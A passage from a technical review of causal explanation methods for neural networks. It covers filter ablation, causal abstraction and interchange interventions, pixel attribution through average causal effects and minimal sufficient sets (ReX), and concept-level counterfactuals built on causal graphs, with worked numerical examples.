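sufficiency = (p with only the group) / p

A filter can be removed by setting its weights to zero. If two filters detect the same wing pattern, the network might give the class "gull" a probability of 0.8 when at least one filter works and 0.2 when neither does. Either filter alone keeps the probability at 0.8, so each has a sufficiency of 0.8/0.8 = 1. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0, while the pair has a necessity of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. *CausAdv* counts a filter as a cause only if removing that filter alone lowers the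 probability of the predicted class, so by that definition neither filter causes the prediction.

Xuan and colleagues address the problem with Shapley values, which average what a filter adds to every possible group of the other filters. In the example, a filter adds 0 on its own and 0.75 when it joins its twin, so each receives 0.375. To save computation, however, they first select the filters with relatively high necessity when removed alone and score the rest zero. This step could exclude the twin filters from the Shapley calculation.

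Xuan and colleagues display the results by adding up the filters' responses to an image, weighted by their scores. In a photograph of a dog sled, the maps marked the sled as necessary for the prediction and the dogs as sufficient. They compared these maps with seven other methods on three networks and two datasets. In all six combinations, the filter maps placed the largest share of their total weight inside the box around the object (e.g. 68.6% against 66.7% for the best competitor with ResNet50 on ImageNet). On a second score, which tracks the class probability as important pixels are removed and restored, the filter maps beat all seven competitors in only three combinations. A version of the method that masks regions of the image instead of filters beat all seven in every combination, though sometimes narrowly (0.707 against 0.706 for VGG16 on birds).

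### From importance to meaning: causal abstraction

These methods find components that matter, but the researcher has to guess from example images what those components represent. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues instead start by writing down a small causal model whose variables people understand. They then match each variable to a part of the network and test whether that part behaves like the variable.

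The test is an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network computes S = a + b and then S + c. For the inputs (1, 3, 5), the causal model has S = 4 and the output 9. For (4, 5, 6), it has S = 9 and the output 15. Copying S = 9 into the run on (1, 3, 5) should give 9 + 5 = 14.

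Here are three invented networks that all add perfectly. Each has two hidden values, p and q, and the last column shows the output for (1, 3, 5) after copying in p from (4, 5, 6):

| Network | p | q | Output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | a + b | c | p + q | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Regrouped | a | b + c | p + q | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Mixed | a + b + 3c | a + b − c | (p + q)/2 | (27 − 1)/2 = 13 |

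No test of ordinary sums could distinguish the networks, but the swap shows that p plays the role of S only in the stepwise network. In the regrouped network, a + b can't be recovered from p and q because the network has already combined b with c.

The mixed network does compute a + b but spreads it over both hidden values. The formulas S = (p + 3q)/4 and c = (p − q)/4 recover the two quantities. To swap S alone, we compute S = 4 and c = 5 for the first input, replace the 4 with the 9 from the second input, and convert back to p = 9 + 15 = 24 and q = 9 − 5 = 4. The output is (24 + 4)/2 = 14, as the hypothesis predicts.

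Trained networks often resemble the mixed one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations until swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects that the causal model predicts. Geiger and colleagues applied this to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match or both differ). The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the results. They found no sets of individual units that matched this algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating one layer.

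The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. A perfect score would mean that intervening on the network and then translating its state into the causal model's variables gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory on this condition and shows that ablation, activation patching and many other methods fit within it. Swaps test the condition only for values that arise from actual inputs, so passing them shows less than agreement under every intervention, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out.

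*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 50 networks on a task in which a pointer determines which handwritten digit the network should classify as large (at least 5) or small. The networks' accuracy on new images of the same kind was not enough to determine which properties of the digits they relied on. When the researchers changed up to two internal variables, the causal model that the task was meant to teach wrongly predicted 52% of the outcomes.

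A single accuracy figure can also hide a pattern in the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the results of individual swaps to separate the inputs on which a causal model describes the network well from those on which it does not. A researcher who is free to change the network can instead train it to pass the swap test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by adding swapped runs to the training data, with the causal model's outputs as the correct answers.

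### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Rotations can recover variables spread over many units, and more flexible maps could recover variables that the network encodes in more complicated ways. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that some activation in each layer can produce any given output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

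If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover both inputs to a swap, compute what the algorithm would output, and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so its success is no evidence of how the network works.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. On the task with pairs of objects, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy in networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story, and non-linear maps reached 100% for models with random weights. However, for an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map,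 probably because the map was not complex enough.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the problem to an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, it is trivial to say that a system implements a computation. Geiger and colleagues answer that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. They note that rotations or other linear maps have been enough for many tasks, and that the choice of maps should depend on the explanation's purpose, especially on how well it supports generalisation and prediction.

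This reply accepts the theorem but disputes which maps are suitable. Generalisation helps to decide, since the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out inputs, so success on new inputs of the same kind is not a sufficient safeguard. Their results give better support to linear maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while a complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps, partly because success with more expressive ones is weaker evidence.

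*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even linear maps can mislead. Suppose a language model computes a value g for the gender of a sentence's subject and a value n that determines whether the verb is plural, and g has no influence on the verb. A linear map can describe the same state by g and n − 2g. Changing g from −1 to 1 while holding n − 2g fixed raises n by 4, which can turn "is" into "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the connection exists only in the map. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and found maps that produced this effect in a real language model.

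They found a more worrying case in arithmetic, where the hypothesis was plausible. To compute 27 + 64 = 91, a model might store the fact that it must carry a one. Copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should then change the answer to 81. The researchers looked for such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They did not find one using rotations, but they did using a slightly more flexible linear map and only two dimensions of the activations. Editing these dimensions could change the answer, but the model hardly needed them to add. When the researchers removed them, accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions.

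Ablation is therefore a useful but inconclusive check on a successful swap. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for a missing component, so a small loss of accuracy does not prove that the model does not use it. They also inspected the geometry of the activations. For a genuine variable, the activations for inputs with different values already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. In the carry example, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, and only the map connected the two.

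## Attributing a prediction to pixels and input features

Tests on hidden components can show that a filter matters, but most people want to know which parts of the image led to the label. Pixels are easy to set, but the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. One causal definition averages the pixel's effect over those values. Another identifies a small set of pixels that produces the label when the rest of the image is masked.

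### The average causal effect of an input

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole network as an SCM and then removes the hidden layers by substitution. If a hidden unit computes h = 2a + b and the output is y = h², then y = (2a + b)². Repeating this for every hidden unit leaves a causal graph with an arrow from each input to the output. The reduced model gives the same outputs as the network but omits the steps in between.

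They define the causal attribution of an input xᵢ with the value α as

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all values of α

The first term is the average output when xᵢ is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The second term averages this quantity over the values xᵢ could take, by default weighting all values between its minimum and maximum equally. A positive attribution means that setting xᵢ to α gives a higher output, on average, than setting it to a randomly chosen value.

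The obvious way to estimate the first term is to write α into every training example, run the network on each one and average the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this too slow and use a second-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the network with a simpler function that has the same value, slopes and curvature at one point. The point, μ, is the average input with xᵢ changed to α. Averaging the simpler function gives

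E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ (∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ) × Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

The sum runs over all pairs of the other inputs. The second derivative measures the network's curvature at μ, and the covariance measures how two inputs vary together. The first-derivative terms are zero because the inputs' deviations from their means average to zero.

Suppose f = ab², and b is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, so its mean is 5 and its variance is 25/3. For a = 3, the value of f at the mean of b is 3 × 5² = 75. The second derivative with respect to b is 2a = 6, so the correction is ½ × 6 × 25/3 = 25. The total, 100, is the exact mean of f for a = 3. Without the correction, the estimate would be a quarter too low.

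An image has too many pairs of pixels for this sum to be practical. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore measure the curvature only along the main directions in which the inputs vary. This cut the time for one calculation on a handwritten-digit network from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

Finally, they calculate the average output for several evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial to them. This "causal regressor" gives the average output for any other α without running the network again, and integrating it gives the average over α. They fitted these curves for a network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. Small petals raised the score for one species, medium petals for another and large petals for the third.

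Partial dependence plots, which Friedman introduced in 2001, show the average output when one input is set and the others keep their observed values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' 2019 method shows the same thing, although they write that no other attribution method offers such a global view. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen proved in *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) that partial dependence plots show a causal quantity, the "natural direct effect" of the input on the model's output. The 2019 paper's contribution is therefore the causal interpretation and the faster calculation, not the curve.

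### Multiplying two inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue for averaging by comparing their method with Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), it is still the most widely used method of its kind. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and follows a straight line from one to the other:

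attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to estimate the average. The gradient at x alone can miss an effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

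Now take f = ab with the baseline (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), the gradient with respect to a is b, which averages 3.5 as it goes from 2 to 5. Since a changes by 1, its attribution is 3.5. If b is 100 instead, the average is 51:

| Input (a, b) | Output | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 15 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |
| (3, 100) | 300 | 51 | 245 | 296 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because a has the same value and the same baseline in both rows. The average causal effect gives a the same attribution in both. If a and b are each uniform on [0, 10], setting a to 3 gives an average output of 3 × 5 = 15. The average over all values of a is 5 × 5 = 25, so the attribution of a = 3 is −10, whatever b is. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that when a function is the product of a part that depends on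 a and a part that depends on b, partial dependence recovers each part up to a constant factor, which here gives the line 5a.

Averaging over b gives a single number for a = 3, which is useful for describing the function as a whole but can mislead when explaining a single case. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so the two attributions from Integrated Gradients should differ. Changing a from its mean of 5 to 3 changes the output by −2b, which is 0 when b = 0, −10 when b = 5 and −20 when b = 10. The average effect of −10 is therefore correct only when b = 5.

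Averaging can also hide an input completely. If f = (a − 5)(b − 5), every value of a and of b has an average causal effect of zero, although the output depends only on a and b. For the same reason, the attributions need not add up to the prediction. For f = ab and the input (3, 10), the attributions are −10 and +25, which sum to 15, but the output of 30 is only 5 above the average output of 25. The interaction between the two inputs accounts for the missing −10. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't consider completeness relevant to a causal method. They are right for average effects, but explaining one person's score would also require the interaction.

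Loftus and colleagues draw a separate curve for each case alongside the average, which shows both the average effect and how the effect varies between cases. For f = ab, the curves for b = 0, 5 and 10, plotted against a, are lines with slopes of 0, 5 and 10, so a reader can see that the average line describes few of the cases.

### An experiment with redundant inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared the two methods on artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around zero. A small recurrent network, which reads the numbers one at a time, classified 98.94% of the sequences correctly. Integrated Gradients gave positive attributions to all three informative numbers, whereas the average causal effect of the third was zero.

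To find out which attribution was right, the researchers replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none. This supports the attribution of zero to the third number, and the researchers conclude that the network never uses it.

That conclusion is too strong. The three numbers carry the same information, so any two can make up for the loss of the other. Replacing even the first number, which clearly matters, changed only 0.2% of predictions. The network might still use the third number when the first two are both uninformative, and replacing two numbers at once would test this. The experiment also gives less support to the other attributions. The second number's attribution was higher than the first's, about 0.7 against 0.48, although replacing the second changed far fewer predictions.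 Attributions measure changes in a score rather than in a label, so the two rankings need not match, but such a large discrepancy deserves an explanation.

### Networks without curvature

The Taylor approximation assumes a smooth network, but the iris network uses ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). *SmoothHess* (2023) explains that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The correction for curvature then disappears, and the estimate of the average output becomes f(μ), the output for the average input.

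The resulting error can be large. Let f = max(0, a + b), where b is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If we set a to −0.5, the output is 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. The approximation replaces b with its mean, 0, and gives max(0, −0.5) = 0. For photographs, μ is a blur unlike any image in the data, so the network's output there may be a poor estimate of its average output on real images.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) gets around the missing curvature by replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function with a setting β:

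SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

A larger β makes SoftPlus more like ReLU, but it also confines the curvature to a narrower band around zero. A very close approximation of the network therefore has almost no curvature at most points, which is the problem SoftPlus was meant to solve. *SmoothHess* instead averages the network's output over small random changes to the input, then measures the curvature of that average. *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for groups of interacting pixels, replaces ReLU with a different smooth function because that function gave less noisy explanations than SoftPlus.

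Averaging the network's actual outputs may be simpler than approximating them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues worry that this average would be imprecise with many inputs, but its precision depends on how much the outputs vary and how many are averaged, not directly on the number of inputs. For a score between 0 and 1, the standard error with 1,000 random examples is at most 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. That is precise enough for the petal measurements of an iris, but a single pixel in a photograph may have an effect smaller than 0.016.

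### Inputs that cause one another

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also assume that no input causes another. The inputs may be correlated through common causes, but setting one must leave the others unchanged. They point out that someone can paint part of an image an odd colour without altering the neighbouring pixels. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, defend the same assumption by distinguishing the data from the objects they represent. A person who walks in front of a bus hides some of it, but the pixels showing the rest of the bus stay the same.

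The assumption is less suitable for tabular data about people. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) discusses a network that predicts income from education, job role and socioeconomic status. In reality, status affects education, and both affect a person's job. In an ordinary network, changing the status input leaves the other two inputs unchanged, so the test can reveal only the direct effect of status. An auditor might accept that status affects the prediction through education but object to an additional direct effect.

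Reddy and colleagues therefore define three effects of changing an input X from x* to x. Z stands for the other inputs that X directly causes.

- The direct effect is the change in the average output when X changes but Z keeps the values it has when X = x*.
- The indirect effect is the change when X stays at x* but Z takes the values it would have if X were x.
- The total effect is the change when X changes and Z responds.

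Suppose education always equals status, and the network predicts status + 2 × education. Raising status from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 2 through education, and a total effect of 3. When inputs interact, the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total, though Reddy and colleagues describe the total as their sum. If the network instead predicts status × education, the same change has a direct effect of 1 × 0 = 0 and an indirect effect of 0 × 1 = 0, but a total effect of 1 × 1 = 1.

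Reddy and colleagues make a network represent indirect effects by adding connections between its inputs that match the causal graph. Each round of training has two phases. The first trains the ordinary part of the network on the real inputs. In the second, the new connections compute every input that has a cause among the others, and training adjusts the whole network, penalizing differences between the computed and real inputs. The method requires at least part of the causal graph and assumes no hidden confounders. For a dataset on cars' fuel consumption, the researchers drew the graph themselves and checked each arrow by asking the language model GPT-3.5.

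They then compared each method's total effects with the true effects, estimated from the data. These are the average errors:

| Dataset | Average causal effect (2019 method) | With connected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Fuel consumption | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Protein signalling | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The new connected networks learned effects closer to the features' real-world effects on all four datasets, although the lung cancer result varied widely between runs. The table doesn't show that the 2019 method misdescribed the networks it explained, because that method was meant to describe a network and the table measures accuracy against effects in the world.

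The connections also have to be present during training, so this approach can't explain an existing network. Loftus and colleagues instead leave the trained model unchanged and attach a separate causal model of its inputs. When someone changes one input, the causal model computes how the others would change, and the trained model makes a prediction from the updated inputs. In one of their examples, parents' income affects school funding, and a model predicts graduates' salaries from both. Even when the salary model is linear, the total effect of parents' income on its prediction follows a curve, because school funding rises with the cube of income.

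### Pixels that are enough for a label

An average over many inputs does little to explain why a network gave one photograph a certain label. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality concerns the causes of particular events. Chockler and colleagues apply it to images by giving each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel has its original colour and 0 if a fixed masking colour covers it. The output variable is 1 if the classifier still gives the original label and 0 otherwise.

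One causal explanation of a label is a minimal sufficient set of pixels. A set is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original label when all other pixels are masked. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient, though a smaller sufficient set may exist elsewhere in the image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds two definitions. A set is necessary if masking only that set changes the label. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller set within it is both.

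For example, suppose a photograph of a bus is divided into four regions, and the classifier outputs "bus" whenever region A is visible or regions B and C are both visible. Region D shows only sky.

| Visible if we keep only this set | Label | Visible if we mask this set | Label | The set is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bus | B, C, D | bus | sufficient |
| B, C | bus | A, D | bus | sufficient |
| A, B | bus | C, D | other | complete |
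| A, C | bus | B, D | other | complete |

No single region is necessary, because the photograph contains more evidence than is required to classify it. Such redundancy is common in real images. In one photograph of a bus, Chockler and colleagues found that the rear tyre alone was enough for the network ResNet50 to classify the image as a bus. In a photograph of a starfish, they found four separate sufficient sets.

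A sufficient set may stop being sufficient when more of the image becomes visible. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 labels a photograph "ladybug". A small set of its pixels alone also gets the label "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The definition guarantees the label only when everything else is masked, not in any surroundings. Kelly and Chockler also define a stronger version, which requires the same label under a range of maskings.

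A small sufficient set can also preserve the label at very low confidence. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a small sufficient set kept that label at a confidence of only 0.04. A larger, complete explanation raised the confidence to about 0.76, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking that explanation changed the label to "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler needed 82% of the image to restore the original confidence. Across their experiments, the average sufficient set covered about 4% of an image, but matching the original confidence took about 53%, so a small explanation may account for the label while leaving out most of what determined the confidence.

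### How ReX searches for the pixels

Testing every set of pixels is impossible, since a 224 by 224 image has 2^50,176 such sets. Chockler and colleagues proved that even checking whether a given set is a minimal sufficient one is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Their program, ReX, therefore finds an approximate answer.

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests the classifier with every combination of them masked.
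2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that contains it. In the bus example, A scores 1, B and C score 1/2 each, and D scores 0. With a finer division, *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, each part of a sufficient set of five would score 1/5.
3. It divides the rectangles that matter into four and repeats the test on the smaller pieces. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, it keeps one visible while dividing the other. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same score.
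4. It repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the scores, which gives a ranking of the pixels.
5. It masks the whole image and restores pixels in order of rank until the original label returns.

The last step is greedy, so it never reconsiders a pixel it has added. The final set is always sufficient with the chosen mask, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. The random divisions matter because a single division can split an object awkwardly. For example, if the decisive detail lies in the middle of the image, all four rectangles may score the same, and the search then has no basis for choosing between them.

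Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by applying the last step to each method's ranking of the pixels. Among the methods were Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to masked images. These are the average sizes of the sufficient sets on ImageNet, as a share of the image:

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
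|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% |

ReX took about six seconds per image in total with ResNet50. Its small sets show that it ranks sufficient pixels first, as its search is designed to do. Integrated Gradients divides a score among the pixels and does not look for a sufficient set. The results were less one-sided when the methods were compared against outlines that people had drawn around the objects. On one dataset, 62% of the pixels in ReX's sets for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM.

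### The colour of the mask

Every result from ReX depends on what replaces the masked pixels. If an image shows a pure black cat in front of a pure white wall, covering the cat with a black mask doesn't change the image. No minimal set can then include any part of the cat, so the explanation consists entirely of wall. With a white mask, it consists entirely of cat. Integrated Gradients has a similar weakness. It gives a black cat no attribution when the baseline is a black image, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel.

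By default, ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the classifier's usual preprocessing, so the mask is not necessarily black. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that virtually every image masked this way is unlike the classifier's training data. They used ReX to compare 15 classifiers on 1,000 images. The average sufficient set covered 5% of the image for one modern convolutional network and 25% for an older one, and in every classifier it was larger for wrong labels than for correct ones. They interpret the size as a measure of how concentrated a classifier's evidence is, but also suggest that it indicates how well the classifier copes with masked images. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because a network might use the same parts of ordinary photographs as another but require more of them when the rest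 is masked.

Kelly and Chockler let the mask value vary by pixel, so a researcher could place the candidate pixels on another photograph. Requiring a set of pixels to be sufficient on many backgrounds would make the result depend less on any one background. In their experiments, however, they kept the mask value at 0.

### Contrastive medical images without a generator

Masking is particularly unhelpful when a label means that something is absent. If a classifier outputs "no tumour" for a completely masked brain scan, the minimal sufficient set for that label is empty. A more useful question is what would have to appear in the scan to change the label to "tumour". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) answers this by building a contrastive example from pixel values that ReX found in other scans.

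The method first runs ReX on all the training images that the classifier labels as diseased and stores the resulting pixel sets. Given an image labelled as healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image and lists the pixel values in that image's stored set. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy image, centred where the set was in the diseased one, and moves each pixel inside the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list. It repeats this step until the label changes. If the image changes too much first, it tries a larger rectangle. Finally, it can smooth the edges of the altered area. A doctor can also choose the location, to test whether a change in one part of the brain would be enough to change the label.

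Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 images of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled as healthy or benign. They compared it with a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model, both of which generate a whole new image. They counted a result as a success only if the label changed and the new image stayed within a certain distance of the original. One of their distance measures was LPIPS, which is designed to match how different two images look to people.

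The version that used complete explanations did best at short distances. It succeeded on 85% of the MRI images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. The GAN also changed the label of most MRI images, but it altered them so much that none counted as a success when the researchers measured distance in pixel values. On the skin images, both generators had higher success rates once larger changes were allowed, as did a much simpler method that pasted the whole stored explanation onto the image and often covered the entire lesion.

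These results reflect the methods' different aims, since the new method makes the smallest change it can find, while the generators are meant to produce convincing images of disease. The generators may also have had too little data, as the skin collection has only 1,250 images in total. The GAN's images resembled one another far more than the originals did, which suggests that it had learned one alteration that worked on almost every image.

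Kelly and colleagues object to generators mainly because a generator is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands, so using one means explaining one black box with another. Suppose the diseased scans in the training data come from a hospital whose scanner makes brighter images. A generator trained on them might add a tumour and also brighten the whole scan, even if the classifier ignores brightness, and a doctor could not tell which change the classifier responded to. The objection is serious, but researchers can partly address it by undoing each change separately and rerunning the classifier.

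Kelly and colleagues' own method also involves choices that affect the result, including the distance measure, the shape of the altered area and the mask that ReX uses. They say that every change can be traced to evidence that the classifier has identified as causally relevant. But ReX showed that the stored pixels were sufficient in their original arrangement, and the method keeps only a sorted list of their values, so a bright ring and a bright smudge could give the same list. Moving the pixels towards random values instead would be a useful control, because it would show how much the stored values contribute.

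The method also does not require its images to look realistic. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit does not need realism, because the aim is to learn about the classifier rather than the disease. If a small patch that looks nothing like a tumour changes the classifier's answer to "tumour", the audit has found a real weakness. But the patch shows only that the classifier can respond to such a change, not that it relies on anything similar in real scans. It also does not show how the classifier would respond if this patient had a tumour, since a real tumour would change the scan in ways that the patch does not. The researchers have not yet tested whether doctors find the images useful.

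## Attributing a prediction to concepts through a causal graph: Parafita and Vitrià

An auditor learns little from a patch of pixels unless someone can name what it shows, so Parafita and Vitrià attribute predictions to concepts such as age, hair colour or make-up. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a beardless face as a woman's, and they ask how the prediction would have changed if the face had had a beard. The same kind of question could expose an unfair classifier, such as one whose predictions of reoffending depend on race.

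Nobody can set the concept "beard" directly in a photograph, so the method needs a model of how the concepts affect one another and a way to generate an image from new concept values.

### Letting a change spread

When one concept changes, the concepts it affects should change too. Parafita and Vitrià illustrate this with drawings of objects in which shape affects size, so changing the shape also changes the size. In parallel work, Denton and colleagues altered one property of a face at a time, and Parafita and Vitrià criticise that work for ignoring such dependencies.

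The face classifier from the first section shows how much this matters. Its "old" score is 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.6B, where A is old age and B is grey hair, and 80% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. If hair may turn grey with age, the average scores are

- everyone old: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78
- everyone young: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22

Making people old thus raises the average score by 0.56. If their hair keeps its colour and only the other marks of age change, the score rises by 0.20. The remaining 0.36 is the effect of age through hair colour.

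The figure of 0.56 measures how much the classifier's scores for people would change if they were old, with all the other changes that age brings. The figure of 0.20 is the difference in score between an old and a young face with the same hair colour, so it reflects the classifier's use of wrinkles and similar signs.

Parafita and Vitrià want the first figure, the total effect. It is useful to someone concerned about how a system treats old people, but it depends on the population as well as the classifier. If more old people dyed their hair, so that only 50% of them were grey, the total effect would fall to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 without any change to the classifier. The second figure would still be 0.20, and an engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs it as well.

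Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, measured the error that results when a change to one property of an image does not spread to another that depends on it. They processed images of handwritten digits so that thicker strokes made a digit brighter. Because they had set this rule, they could compute the correct image for any change in thickness. They then used several models to thicken the strokes. The average pixel error was 17.6 for a model with an arrow from thickness to brightness, and 31.8 for a model without the arrow, which thickened the strokes but did not change the brightness.

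### The Distributional Causal Graph

Parafita and Vitrià call their model of the concepts a Distributional Causal Graph. The researcher supplies the causal graph and the value of every concept for every training image. These values can come from the dataset's labels or from another classifier.

Each concept has its own small neural network, which takes the values of the concept's direct causes and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution. A yes-or-no concept has one parameter, the probability of "yes". The four seasons have four probabilities, and a normally distributed concept has a mean and a standard deviation. In the face example, the network for grey hair takes A and should output 0.8 for old people and 0.2 for young ones.

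The design adapts part of an earlier system, CausalGAN, in which each concept's network also receives random noise and outputs a value of the concept directly. With a distribution as the output, a researcher can also calculate how probable any combination of concepts is. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each concept:

log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ log P(xᵢ | θᵢ), where θᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ)

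Here fᵢ is the network for concept i, and θᵢ are the parameters it outputs. For an old person with grey hair, the sum is log 0.5 + log 0.8 = log 0.4, which matches the 40% of photographs that show such a person.

Training adjusts the networks to maximize the average log-likelihood of the data, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose the hair network gives old people a probability p of having grey hair. Since 80% of them do, their average contribution to the hair term is 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p). This is −0.69 for p = 0.5 and −0.54 for p = 0.9, and its maximum is −0.50, at p = 0.8.

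To draw a new combination of concepts, the model starts with those that have no causes and works down the graph. For a normally distributed concept, it computes

x = μ(direct causes) + σ(direct causes) × e

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the network, and e is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This way of writing a random draw is called reparametrisation. All the chance is in e, which does not depend on the networks, so x changes smoothly when μ or σ changes. Training by gradients can then pass through the sampling step, which allows engineers to build the graph into a larger model.

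During training, each network receives the real values of a concept's causes, but during sampling it receives values that other networks have produced. The same mismatch probably hurt the surrogate of Narendra and colleagues, though a graph of a few concepts has far fewer levels than VGG19 has layers. A close fit also doesn't show whether the arrows point in the right direction.

### From an intervention to an attribution

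To explain the prediction for one image, Parafita and Vitrià proceed as follows.

1. They take the image's concept values and set one concept to a new value.
2. They draw new values for all of that concept's descendants, meaning its effects, the effects of those effects, and so on. Every other concept keeps its value.
3. A generator produces an image with the new concept values. It also receives the original image, so that it can preserve whatever the graph leaves out, such as the background.
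4. The classifier processes the new image, and they record the label or the score.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and average the results.

If the average differs considerably from the original prediction, they call the concept's current value a cause of that prediction.

For example, a young person with brown hair might have an "old" score of 0.1. After do(A = 1), about 80 of every 100 samples have grey hair and score 0.9, and the other 20 score 0.3. The average is 0.78, which is 0.68 above the original score.

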